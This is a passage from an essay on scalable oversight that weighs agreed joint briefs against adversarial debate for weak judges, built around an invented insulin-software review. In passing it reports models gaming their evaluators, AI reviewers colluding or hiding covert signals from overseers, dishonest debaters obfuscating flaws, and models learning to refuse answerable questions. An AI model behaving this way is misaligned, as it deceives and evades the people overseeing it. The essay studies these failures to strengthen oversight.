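# Agreed neutral briefings or adversarial argument: two ways to inform a weak judge of AI systems

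## A judge who knows less than the advisers, and two ways to inform that judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. The supervisor, who can be a person or a weaker AI model that developers trust more, must accept or reject answers, programs and plans without being able to check them fully. Other capable AI systems can help by giving advice. Two such advisers can agree on a single account and give it to the supervisor, or each can argue its own case and attack the other's. Courts have long faced a similar choice between hearing rival experts and appointing one of their own.

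The *judge* is whoever must make the decision, and an *adviser* is any expert or AI system that informs the judge. The judge knows less than the advisers, and so has to rely on them while guarding against them.

### Where the gap comes from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much of the work a human can do. A person can perform some tasks, and an AI system can learn those by imitation. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can still judge. In harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation attached. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that objection either. The objection may also have a flaw of its own that would need pointing out, and so on.

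The volume of AI output can open the same gap sooner. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the quantity to overwhelm human oversight long before the code becomes too difficult for experts, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". AI systems have also taken over part of the reviewing. At a company with a mandate to double its output, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. A person who makes decisions based on AI reviewers' reports is therefore a realistic case. Scalable oversight protocols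 are formal methods for organising that advice, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

Asking the stronger system to explain itself helps less than one might hope. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading an argument one could not have produced does not by itself show whether to accept its conclusion. They cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

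### What a wrong verdict costs

A wrong verdict on one program either lets a bad program through or holds up a good one. Mistakes matter more when developers use verdicts in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a judge scores it, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The judge's mistakes can therefore affect how the model behaves on questions the judge never sees.

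Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider rewarding a bad answer worse than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Experiments by Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, complicate both parts of that view. They trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", usually with another language model as the judge. When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the trained model memorised it for that question and carried almost nothing over to new questions.

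When a judge wrongly rejects a model's answers on one topic during training, the model can learn to refuse other questions on that topic. Among 750 training questions, one model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of new questions about former-state capitals that it could answer before. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the capitals. Random rejections did much less harm. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges doubted the same answers.

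So rejecting whatever looks doubtful is not a safe policy for a judge. However, short factual questions leave little room for a model to develop a habit of bad reasoning, and Elasky and colleagues may still be right about code. Even in Yue and Vance's setting, leniency did some harm. One model trained with a lenient judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for the same model trained with an answer key.

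With longer training, a model can also learn to exploit a judge's weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the model learned to get a "Yes" from its evaluator for wrong solutions, so its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Training on human approval can likewise make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems.

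### A change to dosing software

Suppose a company wants to change the software hospitals use to send insulin doses to bedside pumps. The change rewrites the routine that reads the dose. Two AI reviewers have examined it, and one recommends approval while the other recommends rejection. A regulatory official who cannot read code must decide.

The case is invented, but its central fault is modelled on a real one. In 2023 Insulet corrected its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, which ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, a user who entered ".2" units would see 2 units, and ".20" could become 20, so the app could deliver ten to a hundred times the intended insulin. The agency listed two reported injuries and no deaths. The official's reliance on AI is also realistic, because the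 FDA has begun to use AI in reviewing marketing applications, according to *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*, a June 2026 guest column in Med Device Online.

If the reviewers must first agree on a text, the official might receive this:

> The new routine ignores a decimal point that has no zero in front of it, so it reads ".5 units" as 5 units. The form that nurses use on the ward adds the zero automatically, so doses typed there are read correctly. We disagree only about whether doses imported from the pharmacy's system also pass through that form.

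If each reviewer argues its own case, the official receives two memos. One is in favour:

> I recommend approving the change. It removes a fault that has delayed doses, and it passes every existing test. The ward form adds any missing zero, and a nurse confirms each dose on screen before the pump starts.

The other is against:

> I recommend rejecting the new routine because it can turn half a unit of insulin into five. Doses from the pharmacy's system bypass the ward form, so the only safeguard is a tired nurse glancing at a screen. No existing test covers a dose without a leading zero.

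The official learns at once from the agreed text what the dispute is about. But the text leaves out the delayed doses, the confirmation screen and the gap in the tests. The official cannot tell from the text alone whether the reviewers thought that none of these mattered once they had narrowed the dispute to pharmacy imports, or whether each struck out what hurt its own side.

The agreed text is a *joint brief*, one account that both advisers accept before the judge sees it. A *stipulation* is a single fact that both sides agree to treat as settled, such as how the ward form behaves. The term comes from litigation, where counsel agree on certain facts so that nobody has to prove them (West Virginia Courts, 2023). The *contested remainder* is whatever is still in dispute, here the path that pharmacy doses take through the software. The two memos form an *adversarial presentation*, in which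 each adviser argues for one side and attacks the other's case. *Debate* is the version for AI oversight, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, or one attacks the other's answer.

The usual baseline in debate experiments is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, as if the official read only one of the memos. Results depend a good deal on how the experimenters choose that answer. Some assign the model a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues warn that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak, so they use *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own solution. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add *double consultancy*, in which two models advise the judge without answering each other. This shows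 how much of any gain comes from a second opinion and how much from the exchange.

### Who has to agree, and on what

A summary by a neutral third party can look like a joint brief. If the regulator had hired another reviewer to write one, the official would still get a single document, but neither of the opposed reviewers would have had to accept it. Its value would depend on its author's skill and impartiality. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests an arrangement closer to the third-party summary, in which a separate model watches a conversation between a person and a possibly misaligned AI system and sends the person private advice that the watched system has no say in. A joint brief, by contrast, offers protection because each sentence has to be accepted by an adviser who may have reason to strike it out.

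Advisers who agree on the facts may still disagree on the verdict. In the brief above, the reviewers agree about the missing zero but disagree about approval. If they also jointly told the official that the change is safe, the official would have little left to decide. Jiang and colleagues built a protocol called *Disagreement Resolution* that aims for this kind of agreement. Two AI advisers look for the *crux*, the disputed premise or step that their disagreement depends on, and may change their answers as they go. When the advisers reached a consensus, a weak judge adopted it in 605 of 607 cases. Both advisers may settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, and a judge who defers this readily offers almost no protection against it.

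### Five ways to mislead the official

An adviser, or both together, can lead the official to the wrong verdict in at least five ways:

1. A false statement: the reviewer in favour writes that every dose passes through the ward form, although it has found an import path that does not.
2. An omission: the same reviewer reports, truthfully, that the change passes every test, and leaves out that no test tries a dose without a leading zero.
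3. Slanted wording: a memo calls a tenfold overdose "a formatting discrepancy".
4. A shared error: both reviewers believe that the ward form always adds the zero, because both relied on the same outdated manual.
5. Collusion: both reviewers know that the import path is unsafe, and both keep quiet because each gains from a quick approval.

Omission is already a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues report that in consultancy experiments with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a motive to reveal that evidence, just as it would to expose a lie or a slanted phrase. If the advisers share an error or collude, there is no opponent with such a motive.

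A shared error is manipulation only in a stretched sense, since nobody intends it, but the official ends up just as misled. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two language models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of this false agreement is

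$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose one adviser wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another wrongly accepts 5%. Both would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

Picking advisers from different model families did little to reduce false agreement. In one set of measurements, taken from the models' internal activations, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this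 Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

The evidence on collusion concerns what AI agents can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Motwani and others showing that agents can coordinate covertly by hiding signals in ordinary-looking messages, where an overseer does not notice them.

### Three positions and where they part

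One position is that each adviser should argue its own case, because an opponent has the strongest motive to find what the other side hides. Another is that the advisers should give the judge a single agreed account, because a judge who knows less than both of them cannot properly assess their arguments and may favor the more persuasive side. A third position combines the two: the advisers should agree on what they can and argue only about the rest, so that the judge can spend its limited attention on what is in dispute.

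Much of the disagreement is about whether the judge can tell good arguments from bad, which seems to vary with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved human judges' accuracy, while its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant gains to declines. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Elasky and colleagues attribute part of the variation to how a judge treats an objection. Some judge models checked the objection as a claim, while others only summarised it as testimony and gained nothing from it.

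If both sides must consent to a brief, either can veto a true sentence as well as a false one. The reviewer in favour may refuse to sign any brief that mentions the gap in the tests, and the official would then never hear of it. How much harm this does depends on whether vetoes mostly remove trivia or facts that would have changed the verdict.

Finally, the positions make different assumptions about whether the advisers' interests are opposed. Irving and colleagues designed debate as a zero-sum game, in which one agent wins only if the other loses. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that debate and their own protocol are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. Whether the two dosing reviewers' interests are opposed depends on what each gains from the verdict. If training rewards only the reviewer whose side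 the official takes, each has reason to use its veto against the other. If training rewards both whenever the official decides quickly, either may sign a brief it knows is incomplete.

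## The case for having each side argue

Opposed advisers have a motive to find each other's errors. If a lie is also harder to defend than to expose, the honest side should usually win. And if each reply narrows the dispute, the judge only has to settle the small point that remains. A judge could then reach the right verdict on questions far beyond its own ability.

### From opposed interests to a small question

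Suppose the two dosing reviewers gain from opposite verdicts. The one against will mention the pharmacy imports, which the one in favour would rather leave out, and the reverse is true of the confirmation screen. The official hears about both without relying on either reviewer's honesty.

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly. They decided against it because nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, and two debaters who win together could tell lies that agree. Their debaters still choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, unlike a lawyer, who has to defend the client.

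Their proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test. One reason it might be true is that a lie has to fit everything else the judge may learn. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. The other, who claims the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar now needs another lie, and the dispute soon narrows to a single pixel, which the honest debater can reveal.

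Having each side argue works only if neither can fake the evidence, and it works better if the liar must commit to one claim. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two players revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

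*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dispute about code could narrow. One model has written a large change to a program, and a second model, the reviewer, claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library does not behave that way. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version number without understanding the whole change.

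A debate can be this short because it follows only one path through all the arguments the two sides could have had. That path is good evidence about the others only if each side made its strongest move at every turn.

### What a limited judge could learn in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to ask how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can answer. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one adviser gives it a solution to check, it can answer those in the class NP, such as very large sudoku puzzles, whose solutions may be extremely hard to find but are quick to check.

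Two opposed advisers can take the judge further. Let $H$ be the judge, $q$ the question, and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the statements that the debaters make in turn. The first debater can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

One side has an opening statement for which, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all yes-or-no questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

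Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. One debater states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 halvings only a single number is left. An opponent who plays perfectly will always catch a wrong total this way, and the judge only has to add pairs of counts and test one number for primality.

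But the opponent has to know every time which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. They also doubt that human judges are as reliable as the algorithm. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and some questions require weighing many pieces of evidence together, which a single line of argument may do badly.

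The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a model debate a copy of itself. This evens out the debaters' strength but makes correlated errors more likely.

### Why a decision maker might want partisans

Economists have studied similar questions about interested parties who advise a court, a buyer or a regulator. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider parties who can withhold facts but cannot lie, for instance because the decision maker can check whatever they produce. A sophisticated decision maker who hears from only one party can treat that party's silence as a bad sign. An unsophisticated one takes what it hears at face value, so omissions easily mislead it.

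But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, even the unsophisticated decision maker reaches the decision it would have made with all the facts. Whenever it leans towards a different decision, some party would prefer the fully informed decision and can produce the facts that lead to it. This makes argument between opposed parties a strong safeguard against omission, as long as the parties know the relevant facts and the judge can verify them. An AI reviewer can invent a test result, so the official would need some way to have the test rerun.

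Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the information. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), ask how to get someone to collect it when pay can depend only on the decision. In a simple version of their argument, a search for evidence in favour of the dosing change succeeds with probability 0.4, and a search for evidence against it succeeds independently with the same probability. The official approves the change if only favourable evidence turns up, rejects it if only unfavourable evidence does, and otherwise postpones the decision.

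A neutral investigator who earns a bonus whenever the official decides has a 40% chance of earning it by searching one side. Searching the other side as well raises the chance only to 48% ($2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$), because the two findings may cancel out. If each search succeeded with probability 0.6, the second search would lower the chance from 60% to 48%.

Suppose the official instead hires two advocates and pays one only for approval and the other only for rejection. In the original example, searching raises each advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 24%, while a second search raises the neutral investigator's chance by 8 percentage points. If the official cannot fine anyone, the neutral investigator's expected pay must be three times the advocates' combined expected pay to make both searches worthwhile.

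The advantage of having each side argue depends on the official being unable to pay directly for evidence. A developer who can reward an AI reviewer for each bug it demonstrates has less need for advocates. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the official needs the opposing advocate to be able to find it too.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears the two parties. The parties can again withhold evidence but not fabricate it. Shin finds that hearing the parties is better even when an arbitrator investigating alone would, on average, be as well informed as they are. The arbitrator can hold it against a party that probably has evidence but produces none, in effect giving that party the burden of proof, whereas an arbitrator's own search may turn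 up nothing because there was nothing to find. To do this well, the arbitrator needs some idea of which party is likely to be informed, and so has to draw inferences that Milgrom and Roberts's unsophisticated decision maker never makes.

### Two experts, one of them paid to mislead

All three models rule out plain lies. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Standard theory predicts that a judge will ignore cheap talk from two opposed experts if it does not know which is on its side. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested this prediction with 324 students.

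The students answered maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, each with two possible answers. They had 60 seconds per problem, won 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students as experts for each problem and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were the reverse. Both could lie. The students knew how the experts were paid but not which expert was which.

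When the experts could only name an answer, the students' chance of being right rose by an estimated 14 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 28 points). The students' earnings did not rise significantly. Nearly all the benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the correct answer, where the chance of being right rose by 37 points. Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant benefit from competition on the other problems. The claim in their abstract that competition induces enough truth telling to improve decisions is true only in this limited sense.

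So the students gained from the opposed experts mainly when the experts agreed. The students seem to have assumed that matching answers must be true, and the experts agreed on the wrong answer only twice. This was to be expected, since both experts knew the answer and one was paid to help. Two AI advisers may not know the answer, and they can agree because they share an error.

In other groups, the experts could also argue. Each had up to three chances to give a reason or reply to the other's, and the students then read the transcript. The experts now never agreed, because the helpful one always told the truth and the other always lied. Even so, the students' chance of being right rose by 44 points over the control group, or 43 points when the experts had to pay a dollar for each reason they gave. The theory had predicted no improvement unless a reason was clear enough for students to check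 the answer themselves. This is good evidence that lies are harder to defend, at least when the judge can follow the argument.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) examined whether the students could follow it. The researchers split the students at the median SAT maths score and called a problem hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table shows estimated average earnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents.

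| What the students received | Lower SAT scores | Higher SAT scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts' answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Answers and reasons, free to give | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Answers and reasons, one dollar each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| Answers only, one-dollar fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |

Competition alone did not raise the earnings of students with lower scores, while exchanging reasons roughly tripled them. When reasons cost a dollar, the gap between the two groups was still 11 cents, compared with 12 cents under competition alone. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the gap had barely changed and the estimate was just less precise.

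On hard problems, hearing the experts' reasons helped students no more than hearing only their answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most students could not understand the reasons, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. Fining experts one dollar for lying, without having them give reasons, helped much more. But the experimenters could impose the fine because they knew the correct answers. Someone supervising an AI system on a hard question usually doesn't know them, which makes the fine, the most effective remedy in the experiment, the hardest to copy.

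### Flaws that nobody can find

The students had trouble judging hard arguments, but both of their experts knew the right answer. A more serious objection to debate is that the honest debater may also be unable to find the flaw in the other side's argument. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can say where. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this *obfuscated arguments problem* emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

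One example is a debate about a number that is the product of two huge primes. A test can quickly show that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and asserts of each interval that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but can only guess which. After each guess, the dishonest debater divides the chosen interval again. With ten parts at each of five levels and one flaw at the bottom, guessing finds the flaw in about one of every 100,000 debates. In the prime-counting debate, the honest side always won because unlimited computing power let it see which half was wrong.

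Requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check would avoid this problem, but debate would lose its main advantage, which is that it needs to examine only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the opponent's job instead. In *prover-estimator debate*, one model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. It splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a human to judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the number of points depends on the size of the error.

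Suppose the prover has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that its chance is higher than 90%, it gains 0.1 points with 90% probability and loses 0.9 points with 10% probability, so on average it earns nothing. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from the estimator if it can't find the flaw itself. This in effect moves the burden of proof to the side that made the complicated argument.

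Bets alone would not reward the prover for answering the original question correctly, so it also earns something at the start when its answer matches the estimator's view. If the argument has $d$ levels, an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly all questions. A prover that answers correctly only a fraction $a$ of the time can expect at most

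$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation, and $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. If each subclaim's truth value is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. They defined it incorrectly in their original proof, and a July 2026 revision fixed the mistake.

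Arguments that rest on a body of evidence are more stable than claims that a single exception would refute. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. This gives $\rho = 4$, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance of losing the majority. The claim that none of ten import paths drops the zero from a dose fails if one path does. If each path has a 5% chance of dropping the zero, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 50%, which gives $\rho = 10$. The difference grows with each level, so over five levels training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal when $\rho = 4$, and 100,000 when $\rho = 10$.

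The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the human must judge the final question correctly. The guarantee covers average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The estimator's task may be a bigger obstacle in practice. The bound on its computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when there are ten. The proof also builds the estimator's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it.

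The protocol rejects a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. But wrong rejections also do harm. Yue and Vance found that a model trained with a strict judge learned to refuse questions it could answer. Many of the most important claims in a safety review are that something never happens, and arguments for such claims are unstable in the same way.

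A software developer can sometimes make such a claim more robust by adding many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test doesn't undermine it. For claims that depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for proofs that a computer can check, and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

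## The case for one agreed account

People who favour a single agreed account doubt that a weak judge can reliably follow when an opponent exposes a weak argument. They say the judge cannot tell a good rebuttal from a fluent one, so corrections from the other side may not help. They also suspect that taking sides makes advisers less accurate, because advisers who work for one side come to read the evidence in its favour. In their view, hearing advisers contradict each other makes the judge doubt sound claims along with unsound ones, and adversarial argument uses up the judge's limited attention on points that nobody disputes. They conclude that the advisers should settle what they can between themselves and give the judge the result.

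### What taking a side does to an expert

The law assumes that experts hired by opposing parties will still speak as scientists, but clients and their lawyers expect partisans, as *Adversarial Collaboration* (2023) observes in a discussion of Colorado's water courts. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested the law's assumption in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to assess offenders. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement. The Static-99R is a more structured tool for estimating the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for $100 each. About three weeks later, 108 of them came back and spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked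 for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same files.

On each of the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. In research settings, two experts' scores for the same person fall within two points of each other 92% of the time. Murrie and colleagues also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce that result in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest gap between the two sides' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The effect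 was weaker on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*.

The experts did not notice their own bias. When the researchers sent them the results, public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Telling the experts to be objective would probably have done little, because they believed they already were. However, no group worked for a neutral client, so the experiment cannot show which side's experts were biased, or by how much.

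In court, the parties also pick their experts, which can widen the gap between the two sides' testimony. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists. The more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases. A company could get a similar result by running twenty AI reviewers and submitting only the most favourable report, even if every reviewer was honest.

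An expert can favour one side without saying anything false. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that defence evaluators tend to prefer reporting five-year reoffending rates and prosecution evaluators ten-year rates, though both can be correct for the same offender.

Later experiments have produced smaller or less consistent effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, had 159 psychologists and psychology students assess an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but the evidence they found most compelling did. On a scale from −1 (all of it favouring the defence) to +1 (all of it favouring the alleged victim), those working for the defence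 averaged 0.19 lower than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Half of the participants used a structured method for weighing competing explanations, which made no significant difference.

An advocate of adversarial presentation can reply that the other side will correct much of this. If one expert quotes the ten-year rate, the other can quote the five-year rate, and the judge then has both. The advocate can add that making partisans write together does not seem to make them less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians and advanced doctoral students to evaluate a defendant's criminal responsibility in a simulated case. Before testifying, some of them wrote a joint report with the opposing expert on where they agreed and disagreed. The ratings of prosecution and defence experts differed by 1.87 standard deviations, and writing a joint report did not shrink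 the gap. Part of the gap probably reflects the experts' existing attitudes, which the researchers used to assign them to sides. Only 48 participants completed every stage.

If this result holds more widely, writing a joint brief does little to change either side's thinking. The bias that Murrie and colleagues found is then a better argument for advisers who never had a side, such as neutral experts in court, than for joint briefs.

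### Good rebuttals and fluent ones

A correction helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera looks back on 30 years of research into whether people in court can do this. In one experiment, judges read about a study that a psychologist wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some judges were given a sound study and others one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges were just as likely to admit the testimony when the study was flawed.

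Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. Whatever the study's quality, nearly all of them (95%) said they would ask the court to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed studies' designs. A judge can't learn anything about a study from an objection that an opponent would raise in any case.

Jurors missed the same flaws. Technical language can make this worse by leading mock jurors to rely more on things like how much an expert earned and how often the expert testified, according to research cited in *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017).

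But the advocate can reply with Salerno and colleagues' own experiment. Its 192 participants, in 32 juries of six, heard two opposing experts, one relying on strong research and one on weak research. Every jury heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard one about the flaws in the weaker expert's research. The table shows how credible the jurors found each expert, on a scale from 1 to 6.

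| Cross-examination | Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | Strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| | Weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Credentials and flaws | Strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| | Weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Criticism of the research helped jurors tell the experts apart without making them distrust both, but a clear difference appeared only after six people had talked it over. Before the discussion, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. An official who reads two memos alone is more like a juror before the discussion than after it.

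The form of a rebuttal matters too. In the research Kovera reviews, cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not a test that measured the wrong thing. An opposing expert helped when a visual demonstration showed jurors the flaws. So the reviewer who opposes the dosing change might do better to type ".5" into the new routine and show the official the resulting 5 units than to describe the fault in a memo.

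### When every claim looks doubtful

Without such a demonstration, an opposing expert can make things worse. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors the transcript of a trial in which the defence called an expert, and varied the quality of that expert's research. The prosecution called no expert, one who criticised the research methods, or one who didn't discuss them. An opposing expert led to more guilty verdicts whether the defence expert's research was good or bad, and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. The jurors became more sceptical of all the expert testimony without getting better at spotting flaws.

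Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces this scepticism to two mental shortcuts. Jurors assume that the experts are hired guns, and they take the disagreement to mean that scientists have no consensus. Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, had found the same scepticism in a simulated murder trial.

Scepticism can still be the right response. Suppose an official cannot tell sound claims from unsound ones and accepts 80% of both. Hearing an opponent lowers this to 50% of both. If half of all claims are sound, the official is right half the time with or without the opponent. If only one claim in five is sound, accuracy rises from 32% to 50%, and if four in five are sound, it falls from 68% to 50%. The official might also accept lower accuracy to avoid wrong approvals, since approving a tenfold overdose is much worse than delaying an update.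 Indiscriminate doubt is therefore useful when most claims are unsound or wrong approvals are very harmful, but a judge could get the same benefit with less effort by applying a stricter standard to every claim.

Lower confidence does not always mean lower accuracy, either. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) cites research in which people who saw both sides' arguments in a legal case predicted its outcome more accurately but less confidently than people who saw only one side's.

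Koehler's own experiments concern *false balance*, the practice of giving two sides equal space when nearly all experts agree with one of them. In one experiment, 393 people each read one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed about two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. All participants saw the exact percentages, and some also read one comment from an economist on each side.

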